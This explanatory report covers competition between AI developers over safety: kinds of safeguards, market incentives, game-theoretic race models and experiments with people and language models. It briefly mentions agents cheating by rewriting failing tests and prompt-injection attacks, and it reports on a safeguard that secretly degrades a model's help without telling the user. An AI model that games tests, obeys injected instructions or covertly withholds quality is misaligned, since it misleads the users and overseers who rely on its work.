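# Competition between AI developers over safety: what a safer product costs its maker and does to rivals

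## What counts as a safety feature, and where AI developers compete

Companies that train and sell general-purpose AI models, called developers here, compete for customers, employees and capital. They differ in how much they do to keep their models from causing harm, and competition affects how much they do. A developer with a new safeguard ready can release it now, and may lose sales to rivals without one, or it can wait until they act too. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakens the model's help with building frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at a given time, without telling the user. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected on behalf of small software businesses that a customer who got a bad answer could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake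 or had been secretly restricted.

The net cost of safety is what a developer loses in money, speed and sales by adding a safety feature, minus what the feature earns. It can be negative if the feature attracts more business than it drives away. The first mover is the developer that adopts a feature before its rivals do. Until they adopt it too, the first mover alone bears the cost and receives any earnings.

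### Kinds of safety feature

A safety feature is anything in a product or a release process that lowers the chance of harm. Developers offer roughly six kinds.

- Resistance to misuse. A developer can train its model to refuse help with biological weapons or with hacking, and can add filters that check what users send and what the model answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such filters work very well against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.
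- Reliability. An agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using other software) should do the job without cheating, for instance without rewriting a test that its code fails. It should also ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email, an attack known as prompt injection. Developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show these attacks succeeding less often over time, but still at a fairly high rate when the attacker gets ten tries.
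- Protection of vulnerable users. A chatbot can refuse to explain methods of suicide, for example. In one evaluation ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the most dangerous questions of this sort, but they differed on less clear ones, such as the easiest way to buy a gun in the United States.
- Limits on who may use the model for what. The Fable 5 safeguard belongs here. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and the company's stated reason for enforcing the ban inside the model is to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break the rules. The same limit hinders Anthropic's competitors, so its safety motive and its commercial motive are hard to separate.
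- Staged release. The developer gives a model to selected users first and to the public last, so that faults come to light while few people depend on it. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, lists phased rollouts among the safeguards for models at the third of its four risk levels.
- Published safety frameworks and test results. A safety framework is a set of rules, published by the developer, that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under the version of OpenAI's framework in force in early 2026, a model rated "High" needs security controls and safeguards, and a "Critical" rating means that OpenAI halts further development until its safeguards meet a set standard.

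Safety frameworks are promises, and developers have revised them. Reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

Filters against misuse commonly use classifiers, small AI systems that check requests or answers and flag the dangerous ones. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. The second kind of mistake, called a false positive, is the one paying customers notice. False positives can far outnumber the dangerous requests caught. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging one harmless request in 1,000. In a million requests, it will catch 95 dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of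 the requests it flags are harmless, even though it is right about 99.9 percent of harmless requests. A stricter setting would catch a few more dangerous requests and block many more harmless ones.

The developer must then decide how to handle a flagged request. It can refuse, or it can use a fallback, handing the request to a weaker model so that a customer whose request was wrongly flagged still gets some answer. Under Anthropic's limit on building frontier models, Fable 5 itself still answers, but the safeguard lowers the quality of its help, for instance by altering the prompt.

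### Who benefits from a safety feature

Buyer-protecting safety mainly benefits the customer who uses the product, while third-party safety mainly benefits other people. A product usually has some of both, but buyers have very different reasons to pay for each.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models buyers who have a reason to pay for safety, using travel agencies as the example. Several competing agencies put a chatbot on their websites. If a traveler asks about the terms for canceling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can see that loss in its own accounts, so it will either train the chatbot's model further on its own data or pay the model's developer to make it safer. Its reason to do so is stronger because competing agencies are doing the same.

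Even here the market may supply too little safety. In Tsoy's model, the developer trains the AI once and every agency benefits, but the developer does not suffer when a chatbot misbehaves. It gains from extra safety only through the access fees it negotiates with each agency, and the agencies keep part of the gain. The developer may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks.

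Someone can use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without that person's consent. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this as a typical market failure because the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. A customer who would never make such pictures gains nothing from a filter that blocks them, and the filter will occasionally block a harmless request. A customer who wants the pictures will prefer a product without the filter, so neither customer gives the developer a commercial reason to build one.

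The same holds on a larger scale for filters that block help with biological weapons. Everyone is safer when a would-be attacker gets no help, including people who have never paid for an AI product. A company that buys the filtered model is no better protected than one that buys a rival's, because the protection comes from the filter on the attacker's account.

Some safety features protect both the buyer and other people. Resistance to prompt injection is one example, because a compromised agent may leak its owner's files or send fraudulent emails, which mostly harm the strangers who receive them. Safeguards for vulnerable users are even harder to classify, because the person protected is often the customer and may, in a crisis, prefer a chatbot that answers. About 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or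 mania, according to platform data cited in the *International AI Safety Report*. ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a figure from its product lead in ClawBeat's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* (2026). If the share has stayed the same, the number is now around 840,000.

Courts can make a developer pay for injuries to third parties, which would give it a reason to protect them. It is uncertain how far courts will do this, because harm is often difficult to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread among the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model and the firm that uses it.

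### Where developers compete

How much a safeguard costs in lost sales depends on how easily customers can leave, and that differs from one market to another.

ChatGPT is the largest service among consumers, but estimates of its lead vary widely. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that its share fell below half in June 2026 as Google's Gemini gained. Yet the research firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of web and app sessions across six chatbots that September (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Researchers therefore have to decide what to count before they can tell whether a safeguard drove users away.

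Business customers are fewer and spend more, and the ranking again depends on the measure. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments by US firms that are customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of those firms paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models. Anthropic's lead is wider in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. That report puts Anthropic at 55 percent of large companies' spending on direct access to models, OpenAI at 31 percent and Google at 9 percent. OpenAI leads in a survey by Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Of 162 enterprises that named a main platform for running agents, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11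 percent Anthropic.

Two features of the business market matter more for safety than the ranking does. The first is that firms switch easily between developers. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), drawing on earlier Ramp figures, reported that they switch according to performance, price and rules about data. Kharazian's figures are consistent with this. Only 56.8 percent of the firms pay for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, or about half of those that pay, must be paying both Anthropic and OpenAI. A firm with both accounts can switch the same day if a filter annoys it. The second feature is that revenue is concentrated. One percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, so a safeguard that irritates a few heavy users could cost a developer more revenue than one that irritates thousands of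 light users.

Governments also buy models, for their offices and armed forces, and they write the rules that developers must follow. They increasingly see AI as important to their economic and strategic strength, so they are wary of safety measures that would slow their own developers while other countries do nothing comparable.

Developers also compete for staff, since few people know how to train a frontier model, and for investors, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, and SpaceXAI is also publicly traded, so outside shareholders now have a say in whether a costly safeguard is worth it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

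### The main developers

In December 2026 the strongest models come from three American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceXAI are the other large American competitors, and Mistral is the best known in Europe. Several other competitors are Chinese. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded nine developers on their safety practices. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. SpaceXAI (listed under its older name, xAI), DeepSeek of China and Mistral failed.

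Most of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. According to the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, it has more parameters than any other open model (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). American developers have also released open-weight models, including Meta's Llama models and two from OpenAI in 2025.

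When a developer releases a model's weights, filters on the developer's own servers have no effect on copies that other people run. Refusals trained into the model remain in those copies, but a user with some skill can train them away. The developer also cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. However, an ordinary business that runs the model in-house can keep sensitive data on its own systems. An open-weight model can therefore protect buyers' data better than a closed one, while giving third parties less protection.

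These models have many users but bring in little money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach hundreds of models, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens (pieces of text) processed in the week to November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). DeepSeek held the top two places. Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent were also near the top in October, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). OpenRouter is only one channel, though. At large companies, by contrast, open models account for 19 percent of usage and 4 percent of spending, according to Menlo Ventures. For a developer of closed models, open models matter mainly because users can take them requests that the developer's own filters have blocked.

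### Race to the bottom and race to the top

People who expect competition to erode safety speak of a "race to the bottom", in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals do. Long before it was applied to AI, the phrase described countries that lower taxes or labor standards to attract business. Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a similar mechanism in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They call it "race dynamics", a pressure to deploy systems before anyone has tested them adequately, and they expect it to make every other kind of AI risk worse.

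A race to the top is competition in which one developer's good practice pushes rivals to match it. In AI, the phrase is mainly associated with Anthropic, which has made such a race part of its strategy. Amodei says it means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and letting competition for recruits, customers and press coverage push rivals to adopt them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

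A race to the top and a race to the bottom can happen at once, in different markets or over different features, and people who describe one do not always deny the other. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. In the same essay, he also argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, and proposes that legislation provide for it.

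## Why developers in a race spend too little on safety

Economists and other researchers have used simple mathematical models to study races between AI developers. In these models, each developer chooses the amount of safety that is best for itself, given what its rivals do. The developers spend "too little" in the sense that they end up with less safety than they would all have preferred. The size of the shortfall varies between models, as does whether one careful developer can shrink it.

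### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented an early and much-cited model of this race in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in AI & Society in 2016. In the model, several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c minus s, and the developer with the highest score finishes first and wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because they never build their AI.

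A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is enmity, or how much a developer minds a rival's win. It ranges from 0, where the developer does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all developers know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, how much safety can the leader add without losing its lead?

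1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be slightly below s − Δ.
2. If the runner-up does this, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ. That is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
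4. Overtaking therefore pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety, s, to Δ/e before the runner-up has an incentive to overtake, but s cannot exceed 1. So s = min(1, Δ/e), as in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would expect a payoff of 0.3 from holding back and almost 0.4 from overtaking. The runner-up would therefore overtake and win the race with an AI no safer than the leader's would have been at 0.4.

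Both developers are worse off as a result. If they could agree on total safety, the leader would still win, but its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. The result is worst when the two are level, because neither can then take any precautions without falling behind, and disaster is certain.

In this model, one unit of safety always costs one unit of score. Real safety features vary a good deal in what they cost. One that customers like brings in money, which buys chips and staff, so it slows its developer less than one that customers dislike. The following extension, which is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, allows for this. Let each unit of safety slow a developer by k, where k is the net cost of safety, so that the score is c − ks. The runner-up must now cut its safety by Δ/k to close the gap, and the same four steps give

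s = min(1, Δ/(ke)).

With k = 0.5, the leader from the example can maintain a safety level of 0.8 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent. It can maintain total safety if k is 0.4 or less, but a level of only 0.2 if k is 2. If k is zero or negative, cutting safety gains a developer no speed, so the pressure to cut it disappears. Whether a safety feature sells can therefore matter as much as how far ahead its developer is.

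Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities range evenly from 0 to a maximum, µ, which they vary. Raising µ makes skill count for more relative to precautions, just as lowering k does, and it reduces the risk in all their cases. They think people can do little to change µ, because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research toward approaches where carelessness brings little advantage. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, also varies how much safety reduces performance.

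Enmity is easier to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a commitment by firms to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. This would narrow the gap between the winner of the race and the losers.

### Why more competitors mean more speed

Adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's margin. If each developer's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best developer and the next is one third with two developers and one sixth with five. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula is then 67 percent for two developers and 83 percent for five.

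Something similar happens when developers do not know how capable anyone is. A developer that cuts its precautions raises the danger only if it wins, and with n equal competitors its chance of winning is 1 in n. The more competitors there are, the less its own carelessness seems to matter. The paper describes an exception in which extra competitors make the race safer. This happens when each developer knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than precautions. Only weak developers take risks in that case, and a weak developer seldom wins against many competitors.

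*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result by modeling how developers use scarce resources. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) Developers in the model divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more developers, a larger fraction goes to speed.

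They also find that when the number of developers passes a critical point, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a developer, but the developers still race. In an invented example, four equal developers are racing. Winning is worth 100, every developer loses 200 in a catastrophe, and whoever wins has a 40 percent chance of causing one. The winner's expected value is −20, a gain of 60 from success minus a loss of 80 from catastrophe. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a developer that drops out alone still has an expected loss of 80, because one of the others will finish. If it stays in, its one-in-four chance of winning is worth 15 on average, which reduces its expected loss to 65.

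The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some leaders of AI companies warn loudly about the technology but keep building it. They may also be sincere when they ask for regulation. A rule that binds every developer relieves each one of the pressure to match the fastest rival, so a developer can want the rule out of self-interest.

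In this model, limiting computing power or other resources does not always reduce risk. More resources per developer always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of developers. When there are few developers, extra resources can make the outcome safer because each has enough for both speed and safety. The economists therefore see merit in a cautious public project and in having fewer, better-supplied developers, though having fewer could add to concerns about monopoly.

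### Whether fear of disaster slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger does not by itself stop the race, although a catastrophe would ruin the developer that caused it along with everyone else. In the paper's model, the risk enters every developer's payoff, so it cancels out of the comparison that decides when each one deploys. Making the catastrophe bigger therefore does not deter any of them from deploying.

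Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a different answer. In their model, two developers choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. Before a disaster, each developer's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

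Suppose that the two developers are level and at the threshold. Each can race or pace, which means advancing no faster than the threshold does. If both pace, each gives up some growth of its own but is harmed less by the other's growth, so on balance it loses (1 − g)(α − β). A developer that paces while its rival races loses (1 − g)α, because its rival's growth harms it as much as before. The outcome depends on how these two losses compare with the danger, which Fudenberg and Koh measure by a single rate of disaster for the whole race.

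- When the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. Either developer would gain by breaking out of a shared slowdown.
- When the danger is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both stable. A developer races if it expects its rival to race, and paces if it expects its rival to pace.
- When the danger is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never does.

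With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in the middle region, with a danger of 0.9 and one developer starting with a small lead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing reduces its earnings by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough for it to race.

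The middle region is the most hopeful part of the paper, I would say, if one could be sure of being in it.

In that case, both developers prefer pacing, but each needs some assurance that the other will do the same. Each can give that assurance by pacing as long as its rival does and racing permanently if the rival ever breaks pace. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and developers are more patient. But if safety research starts far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for it to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and the leader's existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

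Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see what a developer has built. A developer that breaks a shared slowdown can build a lead during that delay. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work when the rival notices. The rival can then start racing but cannot undo the lead. In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal work.

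Armstrong and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view of information. With two developers, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither developer knows even its own capability, a 33 percent risk when each knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk when both know everything. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' developers choose only once, so news about a rival can only reveal that the race is close. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can respond to what they see, which gives a promise to slow down some value. Real developers also choose repeatedly, so the case for openness looks stronger, at least once there is a slowdown to protect.

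### The prize and the shared risk

A developer in a race has two reasons to go too fast, which are that it wants to win and that it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes.

Three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Slower capability research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies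 a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. If one rule set the same pace for all three developers to maximize their joint benefit, they would accept a month's delay in exchange for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in accumulated hazard, which for small risks is about the same as the probability of catastrophe. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from impatience and another 0.5 from the developer counting only a third of the danger that its own research adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

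In Gan's results, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. The table includes both cases and some intermediate ones.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule level, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
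| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Race in which each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race in which speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest and developers' failure to count all the danger they add make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the risk between them. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each developer first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is about 65 percent.

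Gan says that these inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that racing developers spend 50 percent of their computing power on research. Gan fitted the strength of the contest to reproduce that figure, so the contest's large role partly follows from that assumption. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explains 44 percent of the improvement on average. The claim that the prize matters more than the shared risk therefore depends on a very pessimistic view of full-speed development.

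A more robust result is that requiring developers to spend more on safety reduces risk much less when they are still free to race. Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer must spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing developers respond by putting all the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. When a common rule limits their speed, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

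Complete openness would work much better in the model. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would make their shared frontier more dangerous. They would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read them too, so this result is more useful for understanding the race than for ending it.

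### What rivals do when one developer slows down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic about a developer that goes first. If it commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be credible, because rivals have no reason to slow down if the developer can quietly speed up again.

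Gan finds that when one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down, do nothing or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But an extra month of lead may also improve its chances by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Which effect is stronger depends on the number of developers and on the size of the prize compared with what each developer is worth without it. For a small step back from an even race among N developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value and speed up if it is less. With two developers the multiple is zero, so any prize is enough to make the rival slow down. The multiple is 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five.

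Gan's main scenario has three developers and a prize of exactly three times the other value, so rivals do not react when one developer cuts its capability research slightly. When one cuts it almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the same restraint binds every developer.

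Some of this disagreement comes from how the models are set up. The cautious developer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model moves resources from speed into safety, whereas Gan's slows down and keeps its safety share fixed. Fudenberg and Koh's game has a different outcome again, in which the rival races until it has caught up and then either paces or races past, depending on what each expects of the other. A developer thinking of being the first to act cautiously would need to know how many serious rivals it has and how much winning the race is worth, and the value of winning is very hard to know in advance. Even in Gan's more favorable case, where rivals do slow down, most of the danger remains.

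### Races without customers

Safety is purely a cost in nearly all of these models. Armstrong and colleagues subtract it from a developer's score, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues deduct it from the resources available for speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the safety threshold rises by itself and profits depend only on capability, so a developer cannot earn anything by being safer than its rival. Gan leaves customer income out of the developers' payoffs and lists this as a limitation of the model.

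A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), includes customers, but as competitors for computing power. Extra safety research has to take chips from either customers or capability research. In the main scenario, taking them from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, but customers get worse service. None of them chooses a developer because its model is safer.

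The race models leave out customers who pay for safety, such as Tsoy's travel agencies, which want a chatbot that will not embarrass them. For a feature like that, k may be small or even negative, and a developer that cuts the feature to gain speed could lose the income that pays for speed. The models fit much better for safety measures that protect third parties, such as a filter against biological weapons or a launch delayed for more tests. A developer may therefore be under pressure to cut one safety feature while advertising another in the same product.

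The models also assume that developers calculate their interests correctly, which experiments with human players can test. They treat the value of winning as given, although it depends on how customers behave. If buyers switch easily between developers, as many businesses now do, a few months' lead may be worth less than it is in the models.

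## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, matched them in anonymous pairs and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy.

### The rules of the race

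In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20 percent chance that it ends, so the average race has nine rounds and the players don't know which will be the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the two are level, they get 50 each.

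Players also earn a few points in every round. They share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and anyone who chose Safe pays 1 point for it. A player's own payoff is therefore:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe can hurt a player only at the end of the race, when the winner (or each player in a tie) may suffer a setback that wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser cannot suffer a setback.

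Two rounds under the 60 percent cap might go like this:

1. A plays Safe and B plays Unsafe. A gets 0.6 points and has moved 1 step. B gets 2.4 points and has moved 1.5.
2. Both play Unsafe, and each gets 2 points. A now has 2.6 points and 2.5 steps, and B has 4.4 points and 3 steps.

If the race could end there, B would win the prize and have 104.4 points, with a 60 percent chance of losing them all. B's expected score would be about 42 points, while A would keep 2.6 for certain. To catch up, A has to play Unsafe in a round when B plays Safe.

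In a race of average length, two players who always play Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect 61 each under the 10 percent cap, 27 under the 60 percent cap and 7 under the 90 percent cap. At the two higher caps, both would do much better if they could rely on each other to play Safe, but each is strongly tempted to play Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. Even under the 90 percent cap, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and the player who makes it can expect about 99 points.

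### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected a player's taste for risk to predict Unsafe moves. They measured taste for risk by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

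The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time under the 60 percent cap and 56.4 percent under the 90 percent cap, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves.

The first of these results is hard to reconcile with theory. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In its main version, nearly everyone plays Unsafe until the cap reaches about 60 percent, and above that almost nobody does. People showed no such drop. In the version that best fits their behavior, successful strategies have only a weak advantage in spreading, and there is a lot of random switching between strategies.

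People appear to have taken some account of risk. The group with a 10 percent cap, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe significantly more often, 64.0 percent of the time. However, this group played after the other two had finished and had a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent cap.

The data did not support the researchers' predictions, so they looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was that the rival had just made one. For a player who was about level and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. This odds ratio is e^0.607, where 0.607 is the coefficient in the fullest regression. If such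 a player had a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, the chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.3. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect) was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it rose to 0.113 when the regression left out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

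Both findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. Checking enough patterns will turn up some that arose by chance, so the finding with a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence until it is replicated with new participants. The effect of the rival's last move has a p-value of 0.002 and is less likely to be due to chance, but its estimated size depends on the method. In a regression that allows each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the odds ratio falls to about 1.3 and the p-value rises to 0.057. Some of the apparent imitation may be due to certain pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout.

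These numbers also don't establish cause and effect, because the rival's moves were responses to earlier rounds. A much better test would have a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from the human participants, and trained a program to predict each kind of player's next move from the state of the race.

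| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1 to 5 | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Cap on the setback risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | The cap for two, the rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as people's, but it plays differently. The rival's last move had 48 percent of the weight in predicting people's choices, but only 7 percent in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. The predictions were poor even for people, with a balanced accuracy of 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

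People also varied far more than the models did. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, and the human participants used all of them. Three of the patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's.

Some models responded to risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played Unsafe under the 10 percent cap and almost never did under the 90 percent cap. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe play fell from 100 percent to 54 percent. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted, playing Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every cap.

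The wording of the prompt could matter more than any feature of the game. Pham and colleagues varied how the prompt described the company's executive, using six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company asking one of these models how to act in a race could get opposite advice depending on how it described itself.

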